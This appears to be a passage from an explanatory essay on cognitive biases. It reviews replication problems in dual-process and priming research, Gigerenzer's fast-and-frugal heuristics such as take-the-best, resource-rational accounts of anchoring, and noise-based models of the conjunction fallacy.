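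On average, believability raised acceptance by 47 percentage points and validity raised it by 32. In a 2005 study by Evans and Curtis-Holmes, time pressure reduced logical accuracy and increased belief bias. Simple guessing would not produce this pattern, because it would move all four acceptance rates towards 50% and shrink both effects. Wim De Neys reported the same pattern in 2006 when people had to keep something in memory as they reasoned. In other experiments, he found that people who committed the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem answered faster than those who avoided it, and that a memory load sharply reduced correct answers.

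Brain imaging gives some further support. In studies of belief bias, regions of the right prefrontal cortex that researchers link to control were active when people overrode their beliefs and answered by logic. However, Evans and Stanovich had few such studies to review, and the extra activity could also come from people working harder at the same kind of thinking.

De Neys has since become a leading critic of the classic view. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reports that later studies and large replications of experiments on time pressure and memory load often found no effect, and that meta-analyses suggest a very small effect at best. In his main example, cooperation, limiting deliberation increased generous choices by only 3.1% on average. Effects on logical reasoning could differ, but the case that correct answers depend on deliberation looks weaker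 than it did in 2013. Experiments that ask people for an immediate answer and then a considered one test that claim more directly. Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process at all.

### Acting on autopilot

People often say they were on autopilot when they acted or answered from habit without attending to the details. This is the everyday form of the two-process view. The best-known evidence for it comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a study of people using a photocopier at the City University of New York.

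An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. Some people heard no reason for the request. Others heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which added no information. Langer and her co-authors expected people to grant small favours out of habit to anyone who gave a reason, and to think about the request only when the favour was large.

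| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The percentages match the prediction almost perfectly. For small favours the empty reason worked as well as the real one, and for large favours it made no difference. But the groups were tiny, and the main comparison depends on five people. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, puts the effect of the empty reason on small favours at 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. The standard error measures how much a figure typically varies by chance between samples. The theory also requires the empty reason to help more with small favours than with large ones. That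 difference is also 33 points, but with a standard error of 19, it could plausibly be due to chance. In addition, a man who knew the hypotheses ran half of the sessions.

In a second experiment in the same article, Langer and her colleagues posted a pointless questionnaire to doctors and to people chosen at random from the telephone directory. The covering letter took either a form the researchers thought familiar, such as a signed request, or an unusual one, such as a signed demand. Doctors returned the questionnaire more often with the familiar form (55% against 32%), but the random group returned it less often (20% against 37%). The researchers had expected the form not to matter to the random group, and suggested afterwards that office workers might be used to a different style of letter.

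I know of no exact replication, and the closest attempt failed.

Valerie Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) used the same set-up with somewhat different wordings. In the first study, people at copying machines let someone go ahead less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they had evidently listened to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result either.

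Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one the experiment is known for. In the experiment, 60% of people granted the small favour without any reason, and 76% refused the large one when the reason was empty. Kahneman later wrote in an economics journal that people rejected bare requests and accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation, which doesn't match these results.

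Training people to think less automatically has not worked well either. *Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases* (Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered attempts to repeat an earlier success with a short online course based on Langer's ideas. The samples were much larger this time, but the course did not reduce biases. It also did not make people more mindful, so the studies do not show whether closer attention would have helped.

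### The stronger claim about hidden cues

Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) presented the two-process view together with the idea that subtle cues in the surroundings steer most of what people do, although the first does not imply the second. One chapter cited priming experiments to show that such cues work without people's knowledge. According to *The Psychologist*, Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option".

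In the most famous of these experiments, published by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows in 1996, students rearranged scrambled sentences and then walked down a corridor. Those whose sentences contained words related to old age walked more slowly. The effects were very large (d = 1.04 and 0.79), but each of the two studies had only 30 participants. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues used a larger sample and an objective measure of speed, and found no effect. When they led the experimenters to expect slow walking, the effect appeared, which suggests that experimenters can produce it unintentionally.

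Replicability-Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critic's review, combines 15 tests of the old-age effect published by 2012. After a correction for unpublished failures, the estimate is d = 0.42, but the margin of error runs from just below zero to 0.71, so those studies were inconclusive. Later research on many kinds of priming was more decisive. In a 2023 meta-analysis that the review cites, the preregistered studies had an average effect of just 0.02.

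Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan (2017), in *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck*, examined the evidence in Kahneman's chapter. All 31 results they analysed were statistically significant, yet the typical study had an estimated power, or chance of reaching significance, of only 57%. If every study had that chance, all 31 would succeed about once in 37 million attempts. Failed studies must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have analysed their data in ways that favoured success.

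Kahneman had already warned priming researchers in 2012 that he saw "a train wreck looming", according to The Scientist. In 2017 he posted a reply to Schimmack and his co-authors, which he confirmed to Retraction Watch was his own. He still believed that cues can sometimes prime actions, but accepted that the effects could not be as large or as robust as he had written. He also admitted to putting too much trust in small samples, an error that he and Tversky had described in other researchers in their first joint paper. He wrote that he had known enough to be more cautious but "did not think it through".

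## The ecological view: simple rules that fit their surroundings

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that simple rules, or heuristics, are usually an asset, whereas the two-process view presents them mainly as a source of wrong answers that deliberation has to catch. He thinks people rely on heuristics because they work, sometimes better than methods that use more information, and that systematic errors appear when someone applies a rule in surroundings that don't suit it. Researchers in his programme try to describe the rules exactly enough to run them on a computer, and to find out where each one succeeds. A heuristic's ecological rationality is how well it works in a particular environment.

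### Scissors and small worlds

Gigerenzer built on the work of Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who proposed in the 1950s that people "satisfice". A house-hunter, for example, decides what would be good enough and takes the first house that meets that standard, without surveying the whole market. Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's ability to compute as the other, because both are needed to explain it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complained in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* that psychologists had studied only the mind. Most had reduced Simon's idea of bounded rationality to the claim that people have limited minds, and still judged people's reasoning by the rules of logic and probability.

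Gigerenzer took his other main premise from Leonard Savage, an American statistician. Savage set out axioms for expected utility theory in 1954, but he thought they applied only in "small worlds", where a person knows every possible state of affairs and every consequence of each action, as in a lottery but not in a product launch. According to Gigerenzer, Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen things can happen, or where the problem is too large for anyone to work out the best answer. In chess, for example, a best line of play exists, but no person or computer can find it.

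Most of the puzzles psychologists use to reveal errors are small worlds, because the question supplies all the information and the answer can be proved. If most of life is uncertain, people's scores on these puzzles may be a poor guide to how well their rules serve them. But Savage's limit doesn't apply to every error. The conjunction rule doesn't require a complete list of outcomes, so people who rank "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" break it in a large world as well as a small one. Gigerenzer explains errors on the screening test separately, arguing that people handle natural frequencies better than probabilities.

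He also objects to explaining errors by one-word labels. Psychologists have used "representativeness" to explain both why gamblers expect black after a run of reds (a mixed sequence looks more like chance) and why basketball fans expect a player who has just scored several times to score again (even a short run looks typical of whatever produced it). Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, reply that if similarity can explain two opposite expectations, it rules out neither. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure similarity without defining it beforehand. They did measure it for Linda and Tom W., so the complaint has more force against the explanations of roulette and basketball.

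### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein wanted a rule that could be wrong in a way anyone could check. They chose a simple task, in which a person decides from memory which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person may know some relevant facts, or cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives, counting only the pairs in which one city has the feature and the other lacks it:

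validity = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers).

The football cue has a validity of 0.87, because the city with the team is the larger one in 87% of such pairs. The heuristic called take-the-best uses these cues one at a time. If the person has heard of only one of the cities, they choose that one. If they have heard of both, they follow three rules:

1. Search: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
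2. Stopping: stop at the first cue that one city has and the other does not.
3. Decision: choose the city that has it. If no cue separates the two cities, guess.

Here is how the rules apply to Cologne and Düsseldorf, with the facts as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recorded them in the 1990s.

| Cue | Validity | Cologne | Düsseldorf | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No | Go on |
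| Former exposition site | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | Go on |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | Yes | No | Stop and choose Cologne |

The answer is correct, since Cologne had about 954,000 inhabitants and Düsseldorf about 576,000. Only one of the six remaining cues distinguishes the cities, because Düsseldorf is a state capital and Cologne is not. A person using take-the-best stops before checking that cue. Someone who counted all the features would have found five for each city and had to guess.

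The same procedure gives the wrong answer for Essen and Stuttgart. Both had been exposition sites and neither was the national capital, but only Stuttgart had a team in the top league. Take-the-best therefore gives Stuttgart, although Essen had about 47,000 more people. Everyone who knows these facts and uses this rule will make the same mistake, so the error is systematic, even though the rule does well across the full set of pairs.

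The cue that ends the search determines the choice, no matter how many weaker cues point the other way. Decision theorists were suspicious of this feature. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called a closely related procedure "naively simple" and doubted that it would often pass a test of reasonableness, but did not report such a test.

### When knowing less helps

The first step of take-the-best, choosing the only city one has heard of, is itself a heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, call it the recognition heuristic. If a person recognises only one of two objects, they infer that it scores higher on whatever they are judging. This works only where recognition is correlated with that score.

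The recognition heuristic also requires some ignorance, because a person who recognises every option can't use it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. About two-thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all the Germans, roughly half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. The groups were far too small to prove anything, but the mathematics shows how such a result could arise.

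Suppose a test covers every pair that can be made from N cities, and a person recognises n of them. Let α be the recognition validity, the chance that a recognised city is larger than an unrecognised one. Let β be the knowledge validity, the chance of a correct answer when the person recognises both. When they recognise neither, they guess and are right half the time. The expected share of correct answers is

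f(n) = 2 × (n/N) × ((N − n)/(N − 1)) × α + ((N − n)/N) × ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) × ½ + (n/N) × ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) × β.

Each of the three terms is the share of pairs of one type multiplied by the chance of getting that type right. With 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs. For a person who recognises 50 of them, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the pairs divide as follows.

| Cities recognised in the pair | Pairs | Chance of a correct answer | Expected correct answers |
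|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Both | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |
| Neither | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 0.676 | 3,347.5 |

This person gets about 68% right. A person who recognises all 100 cities must rely on further knowledge for every pair and gets 60%, while someone who recognises none gets 50%. The expected score is highest at 60 recognised cities, and each further city a person learns to recognise lowers it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect and prove that it occurs whenever α is greater than β and both stay constant.

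The last condition is a strong one. Pachur points out in *Recognition-based inference* that the result assumes the two validities are unrelated to the number of objects a person recognises, but in life they may well change as a person learns. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tried to allow for this by simulating a learner who came to know German cities in order of fame, based on a survey of 67 Chicago students. With two cues about each city, the learner still did worse after recognising all 83 cities than after recognising only 23, but with nine cues the effect nearly disappeared.

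The advantage of knowing less is small in people. Fifty-two American students scored 71.4% on pairs of German cities and 71.1% on pairs of American ones. The near-tie is surprising, since they knew much more about their own country, but it is hardly evidence that ignorance gave them an advantage. In another experiment, 16 Munich residents repeatedly saw the names of American cities over four weeks, and their accuracy on repeated questions fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. They had apparently begun to treat names they recognized from the experiment as if they had known them beforehand. The drop was barely statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction.

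The evidence on why recognition carries information is better. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted how many articles in the *Chicago Tribune* mentioned each of the 83 German cities. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with the city's population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it. Larger cities get more coverage, and readers remember the names. This leads to errors when a city's coverage doesn't match its size. Essen and Dortmund were large but rarely in the news, and few Americans recognised them. Many of the students thought Bonn, the 23rd largest city in Germany, was the largest, presumably because it had been the West German capital for decades.

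### Why ignoring information can improve prediction

A person who ignores a relevant fact gives up accuracy for speed when they already know how much weight each fact deserves. But people usually have to estimate the weights from a limited number of past cases, and their estimates can be wrong.

Statisticians divide the average squared error of such predictions into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

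When many people learn about the same thing from different samples of experience, bias in the statistical sense is the gap between the average of their conclusions and the truth. Variance measures how widely their conclusions scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the outcome that no one could predict. Before noise, a method with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 2² + 1 = 5, while a method with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9. The biased method is better, even though it misses in the same direction on average.

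Flexible methods tend to have low bias and high variance because they can match almost any pattern, including patterns that occur in a sample only by chance. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in the year 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and used them to predict the other days. The more bends a curve could have, the better it matched the 30 days, but predictions improved only up to a polynomial of degree 4, a fairly smooth curve, and then got worse. In a second, artificial example, the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the curve of degree 10 could have matched the true pattern exactly.

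Take-the-best benefits in the same way. A person using it needs to know only how the cues rank and which way each one points. They do not estimate how the cues overlap, although they often do. For example, German cities with a football team are also more likely to have a fast train service. Ignoring the overlap can add bias, but it leaves fewer quantities to misestimate from a small sample. As experience accumulates, the scatter in the estimates shrinks, and a method that does estimate the overlap should catch up.

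The ecological view can therefore explain systematic error without appealing to laziness or failed deliberation. People who have to learn from a few noisy examples will predict better if they accept some consistent errors. But this argument applies only to prediction from samples. The bat-and-ball problem gives all the information needed to calculate the answer, so the wrong answer of ten cents can't be explained as a bias that reduces variance.

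### Contests with regression

In their first test, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with several other methods, including multiple regression. Regression gives each cue a weight, allowing for its overlap with the others, and adds up the weighted cues. They simulated people with different amounts of knowledge and tested them on all 3,403 pairs of German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants. Take-the-best gave the correct answer 65.8% of the time and regression 65.7%. On average, take-the-best required looking up 5.9 of a possible 20 pieces of information.

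Gigerenzer and Goldstein had calculated the regression weights from the actual populations of the cities in that contest, so regression was scored on cases it had already used. This gave regression an advantage, which makes take-the-best's tie more impressive, but the contest did not test how well either method would predict new cases.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the methods on 20 data sets, on subjects such as house prices, mammals' sleep and the drop-out rates of Chicago high schools. They fitted each method to one half of a data set and tested it on the other half. The methods included tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all the same weight. Regression fitted the first half best. On the second half, take-the-best and tallying were both more accurate on average than regression, and take-the-best used an average of only 2.4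 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two. When Gigerenzer's group asked experienced decision theorists to predict the results, they consistently expected take-the-best to trail by 5 to 10 percentage points.

A few years later Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger competitors, including a neural network. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, and lost when they had learned from more. But Chater's team tested the methods on all the cities, including those used for learning, which favours a method that memorises its examples. Henry Brighton repeated the comparison using only cities the methods had not learned from, and take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

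Take-the-best can lose its advantage over regression when there is more data to learn from. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the house-price data, which has ten cues for each of 22 houses. Take-the-best was better than regression at predicting which of two houses would sell for more after learning from 20 pairs of houses, but regression was better after 100 pairs, as expected from the argument about variance.

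Another example comes from finance. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for the best-known method of dividing money among investments, which aims for the best balance of risk and return. He divided his own retirement money equally. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared the equal split with 14 more elaborate methods on seven investment problems, giving the elaborate methods ten years of past data for each forecast. None of them consistently beat the equal split, which came first on one measure of performance and fifth on another.

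### Whether the favourable cases were hand-picked

Most of these contests came from Gigerenzer's own group, which could have chosen data that suited take-the-best, since a rule that ignores information is bound to win on some data sets. It eases this concern that ten of the 20 data sets came from a regression textbook whose author had no reason to favour the rule, and that Parpart's team, which is critical of the programme, found the same advantage in small samples.

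A stronger criticism concerns the form of the contests. Czerlinski and her colleagues turned every measurement into a yes-or-no cue, based on whether it was above or below the median. A house with eight bedrooms then counted the same as one just above the median. This discarded detail that regression could have used but take-the-best could not. Every contest except the one on investments also asked for a choice between two options, while many decisions call for an estimate or a plan. The results show that simple rules can beat standard statistical methods under realistic conditions, but not how often people face those conditions.

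Gigerenzer and Brighton look for environments where take-the-best fails. In one artificial case, the cues were unrelated to one another, and each outweighed all the cues below it combined. Based on earlier proofs, this setting seemed ideal for take-the-best, because the rule has no bias there. Yet a more laborious version of the rule, which recalculates the value of each cue in light of the earlier ones, predicted better because its variance was lower. So researchers can misjudge which rule will do best in an environment even when they have a complete description of it. For the same reason, saying after the fact that a rule must have suited some other environment does little to explain an error.

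The charge of hand-picking also applies to some of the evidence for bias. Most consonants are more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, but the five in Tversky and Kahneman's letter experiment (K, L, N, R and V) are all more common as the third. A person who always answered "first" would be wrong on all five but right about most consonants.

Evidence that a rule can succeed does not show that people succeed. Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, agrees with Gigerenzer that researchers should judge people's behaviour by how well it serves their goals, but finds that people often fail to reach those goals and that the most optimistic claims of Gigerenzer's programme lack support. Whether ecological success would make a person rational is a separate question.

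### How people know which rule to use

Gigerenzer describes the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics. People have to choose which heuristic to use, and choosing well might require the knowledge and calculation that heuristics were supposed to make unnecessary. If people choose badly, they don't benefit from having another heuristic that would have worked.

Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that psychologists are far from fully understanding how people choose, mostly unconsciously, which heuristic to use. Part of their answer is that what people remember limits which ones they can use. Suppose a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 has to bet on a match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. If she has heard only of Roddick, she can use the recognition heuristic and bet on him, and she would have won. Someone who knows several facts about both players can't use that heuristic but can use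 take-the-best.

This explains which rules are available, but the objection is about which are suitable. Someone who has heard of only one of two diseases can always infer that it is the more common one. But newspapers also report on diseases because they are rare and alarming, and nothing in memory shows whether a disease is familiar for that reason or because it is common. The person would have to learn, from experience or from other people, that recognition is a good guide to the size of cities but a poor guide to the frequency of diseases.

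A related objection is that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already ranked the cues. Working out the validity of nine cues for 83 cities means going through thousands of pairs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested a version in which people look up the cues in random order and need to know only whether each one suggests a larger or smaller city. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and by about 4 points for people who knew everything about every city. So a rough ranking might be enough, at least for German cities, although this result comes from the 1996 contest and not from a test on new cases. People also seem to adjust when they are unsure of the ranking. When they face a new kind of problem, a substantial proportion keep looking until they find two cues that favour the same option.

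### Whether people follow these rules

A heuristic could predict well even if nobody uses it. The evidence that people do use one is strongest for the recognition heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer gave 22 Chicago students pairs of German cities, and when the students recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average.

They might have done so after weighing other facts, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer tried to set recognition against a competing cue in a second experiment. Twenty-one students learned that 9 of Germany's 30 largest cities had top football teams, and that a city with a team was larger than a city without one in 78% of pairs. They also learned the names of four well-known cities with teams and four without. Then they had to pick the larger of two cities, one they had never heard of and a familiar one they knew had no team. The football cue favoured the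 unknown city, which might have a team, but the students chose the familiar city in 273 of 296 cases. Goldstein and Gigerenzer conclude that the students relied on recognition alone.

The football cue was too weak to show this. Of the 22 cities whose status the students had not been told, 5 had teams. On the football evidence alone, then, the chance that the unknown city was larger was

(5/22) × 0.78 + (17/22) × 0.50 ≈ 0.56.

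In an earlier survey of Chicago students, the cities they recognised were larger than the ones they did not in about 80% of comparisons. A student who weighed recognition against a cue that was right 56% of the time would also have chosen the familiar city. The results therefore fit equally well with the recognition heuristic and with its main rival, the view that people weigh cues against each other.

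The evidence for take-the-best is more mixed. In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Newell and Shanks varied the task conditions across three experiments. People used the rule more when information was expensive, when they knew how valid each cue was, and when the cues fully determined the outcome. Even so, individuals differed a great deal, and much of their behavior was inconsistent with the rule. The stopping rule had the least support, since many people kept looking after finding a cue that separated the options. Take-the-best seems to describe some people under some conditions, and having to pay for information is one of the main conditions.

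### Heuristics as extreme prior beliefs

Parpart and her colleagues accept that simple rules often predict well but dispute the reason. Their argument uses Bayesian inference, in which a person combines a prior belief, held before seeing the data, with what the data show. Ordinary regression has in effect no prior, so it follows the data wherever they lead. A common remedy, called ridge regression, is to choose the weights that minimise

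squared error on the known cases + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

The second term penalises large weights. It has the same effect as a prior belief that the weights are probably close to zero, and a larger θ corresponds to a stronger belief. When θ is zero, the method is ordinary regression.

Parpart's team added the assumption that a person already knows which way each cue points, and averaged over all the weights that the prior and the data allow. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink towards zero but also become more equal. Only their relative size matters in comparing two options, so in the limit of an infinitely strong prior the method amounts to counting the cues, which is tallying. A second model penalises only the terms that represent overlap between cues. With an infinite penalty, and a decision rule that follows the single strongest cue, it gives the same answers as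 take-the-best.

A continuous range of methods lies between ordinary regression and the heuristics. These methods use all the information but give some of it less influence. Parpart's team tested this range on the same 20 data sets. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every set, whether the sample was small or large. In the version of the test that gave the methods the direction of each cue from the start, even regression did better than tallying.

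This seriously weakens the strong form of less-is-more, the claim that throwing information away is the best policy even when using it takes no time or effort. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that simple rules predict well because they build in assumptions that suit many environments. The intermediate methods also have an advantage that a person would lack, because Parpart's team could try many strengths of prior and see which one worked, whereas someone facing a new problem has to choose one in advance.

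The mathematics doesn't show which strategies people use. If the brain can manage the intermediate calculations, people may only appear to use take-the-best, because their more sophisticated strategy often gives the same answers. If it can't, they may use the heuristics as easier approximations to a better method. Their errors would then come partly from saving effort, which is the explanation Gigerenzer set out to replace.

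## The cost-based view: limited computation and unequal mistakes

Thinking uses time and attention that a person could spend on something else, so it can be sensible to accept a worse answer that takes less work. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Running from a harmless noise wastes a minute, while ignoring a dangerous one may be fatal. Resource rationality explains biases by the time and attention that thinking uses, and error management theory explains them by the unequal harm of different mistakes. Under either theory, a bias can be the best trade-off available.

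### The price of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best procedure for a decision as the one, among all those a person's brain can carry out, with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking.

The benefit depends on how good the resulting judgement or choice is for the person, and the cost depends on the time, memory and attention the thinking takes and what else the person could have done with them. Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can predict better than a complex one even when extra information has no cost. Under Lieder and Griffiths's definition, a rule can be the better choice even if it is less accurate than a fuller analysis.

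Suppose one of two buttons pays out on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time. People often press each button about as often as it pays, which wins only

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues suggested that people call a single outcome to mind on each trial and press the button that paid in it. Calling three to mind and following the majority would raise their win rate by about three percentage points, to about 61%, which may not be worth the extra time. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) points out that people press the better button more often when the rewards are larger, which the theory requires.

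One objection is that finding the best procedure could take more thought than the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to find it themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly done so for them. Those processes are imperfect, so we shouldn't expect people's procedures to be exactly the best ones. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

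In at least one kind of task, people score lower than they could because they take too long to decide. They watch moving dots and earn points for each correct judgement of the direction, so looking longer means fewer mistakes but also fewer judgements. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out how long a person should look at the dots to earn the most points. Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen reported in 2014 that people look for longer than that.

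### Anchoring as an early stop

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) used the same reasoning to explain anchoring. In their model, a person starts from the anchor and considers a series of small random changes to it. They are more likely to keep a change if it makes the estimate more plausible given what they know. After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the estimate. But the early steps improve accuracy the most, so a person who weighs that improvement against the time each step takes will stop while the anchor still has some influence.

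A simplified example shows why. Suppose the anchor is 100 units away from the estimate that a person's knowledge supports, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The first step removes 20 units, the second 16 and the third 12.8. If the effort of a step is as undesirable as 5 units of error, the seventh step is still worth taking because it removes 5.2 units, but the eighth, which would remove only 4.2, is not.

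| Cost of each step | Steps worth taking | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 21.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 41.0 |

The distance left is always on the anchor's side, so the error is systematic even though the person stopped at exactly the right moment.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the explanation in two experiments that varied the costs of time and errors. People adjusted less when the cost of time was higher and more when the cost of errors was higher. This held both for numbers supplied by the experimenter and for starting points that people thought of themselves. The result for supplied numbers is more surprising, since earlier studies had often found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the pull of a supplied number. Joseph Simmons and colleagues had suggested a reason in 2010, when they found that such payments help only if people know which way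 to adjust.

The Nairobi experiment, in which a reward a hundred times larger hardly improved accuracy, is harder to explain. Such a reward should make the cost of each step a hundred times smaller relative to the cost of an error. In the example above, the cost of a step would fall from 5 units to 0.05, and the person should take 27 steps instead of 7, which would leave a distance of only 0.24. The bat-and-ball problem creates a similar difficulty, because checking "ten cents" takes one addition, which is little effort when a month's income is at stake.

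A defender can answer that extra steps are useless to someone who doesn't know which steps to take. This is plausible and fits the definition, which covers only procedures that a person can carry out. But then the error comes mainly from a lack of knowledge rather than from the cost of thinking.

### How random noise becomes a bias

A limited mind also makes random slips. These normally cancel out in an average, but Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, described a case in which they don't. In their model, people judge an event's probability by counting the memories that contain it. People have a small chance d of misreading each memory, mistaking one with the event for one without it, or the reverse.

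Take 100 memories, 5 of which contain the event, and let d be 0.1. On average, the person misses 0.5 of the 5 real events but wrongly counts 9.5 of the 95 others. The count comes to 5 − 0.5 + 9.5 = 14. Both kinds of memory are equally easy to misread, but there are far more non-events to misread. In general, if P is the true probability,

mean estimate = (1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.14, 0.95 becomes 0.86, and 0.5 does not change. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people's estimates shift away from the extremes in this way, a pattern they call conservatism.

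The formula also explains why people's estimates for the parts of something often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Suppose a fire must have had one of four equally likely causes. The formula turns each probability of 0.25 into an estimate of 0.30, so the four estimates add up to 1.20, while the estimate for "one of these four causes" is only 0.90. With just two possibilities the errors cancel, as with 0.14 and 0.86, and people's estimates for an event and its opposite do add up to about 1 on average.

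Costello and Watts looked for other sums in which the noise should cancel. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The noise adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so people's estimates should obey this rule on average even when every one of them is biased. In their experiments the total was close to zero. They took this as evidence that people follow the probability calculus apart from the noise, because errors from a collection of unrelated heuristics would not be expected to cancel. The result is less decisive than it seemed because, as they later acknowledged, a rival theory makes the same prediction. It holds that people judge "A and B" by taking a weighted average of the probabilities of A and B, which is not how probability works.

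### Conjunction errors

In the noise model, people make conjunction errors by chance. If someone like Linda has a 0.05 probability of being a bank teller and a 0.04 probability of being a feminist bank teller, the mean estimates with d = 0.1 are 0.140 and 0.132. The means are in the right order, but they are so close that many individual pairs of estimates will be reversed. The error should be most common when one part of the conjunction is unlikely and the other is likely, because the conjunction is then nearly as probable as its less likely part.

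This is roughly what experiments show. John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon found in 1996 that up to about 85% of people made the error when one part was likely and the other unlikely, but as few as 10% did when both were unlikely. The noise model also accounts for errors that representativeness explains poorly. In 1991 Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about conjunctions such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz", which don't describe a single person who could be compared with a type. They also asked about aliens on imaginary planets, for which people have no types. People made the error as often as in the standard problems. Substituting resemblance for probability may still explain much of how people answer the Linda problem, but it can't be the only cause of the error.

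The noise model has difficulty explaining the Linda problem. If the noise is the same for both statements, the average estimate for the conjunction can't exceed the average for "bank teller", so chance alone would lead people to rank the conjunction higher at most half the time. In the original study, 85% did. Costello and Watts argued that the wording had inflated this figure. When experimenters ask people to bet, or add "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, the error rate falls to between 10% and 50%. When they ask how many women out of a group fit each description, it is usually between 20% and 40%. However, Tversky and Kahneman's rating scale was also meant to prevent misreadings, and 82% of people still made the error when using it.

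*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) accepts that rates of 80% or more challenge the model, and revises it. The paper assumes that people misread conjunctions slightly more often than single events, at a rate of d + Δd, because deciding whether a memory fits "A and B" takes two judgements. The extra noise pulls the mean estimate closer to 0.5. If Δd is 0.02 in the example above, the mean estimate for "feminist bank teller" rises from 0.132 to about 0.150, which is above the 0.140 for "bank teller", so most people would make the error.

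Two experiments by Jiaying Zhao and colleagues give some independent support for the extra noise. People looked at sets of coloured shapes and estimated, for example, how many were red or how many were red squares. Their estimates for the conjunctions generally varied more and were further from the truth. Costello and Watts also simulated Fisk and Pidgeon's results, and the simulated error rates differed from the real ones by an average of only 3.9 percentage points. But for each conjunction the program searched through the possible values of its probability, which makes a good fit easier to get. Even so, it gave only 66% for the highest error rate, where Fisk and Pidgeon had found 84%.

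Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, doubt that noise explains the conjunction fallacy at all. They and other researchers think people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. Suppose a woman with a music degree is a keen climber. She is more likely to own an umbrella than to teach the violin, so "climber who owns an umbrella" must be more probable than "climber who teaches the violin". But people may rank the violin teacher higher, because a music degree is evidence for teaching music but not for owning an umbrella. Experiments have found such reversals. Noise that pulls every estimate towards 0.5 by the same proportion would not change the order, although Costello and Watts have replied that their model can produce the reversal with suitable settings.

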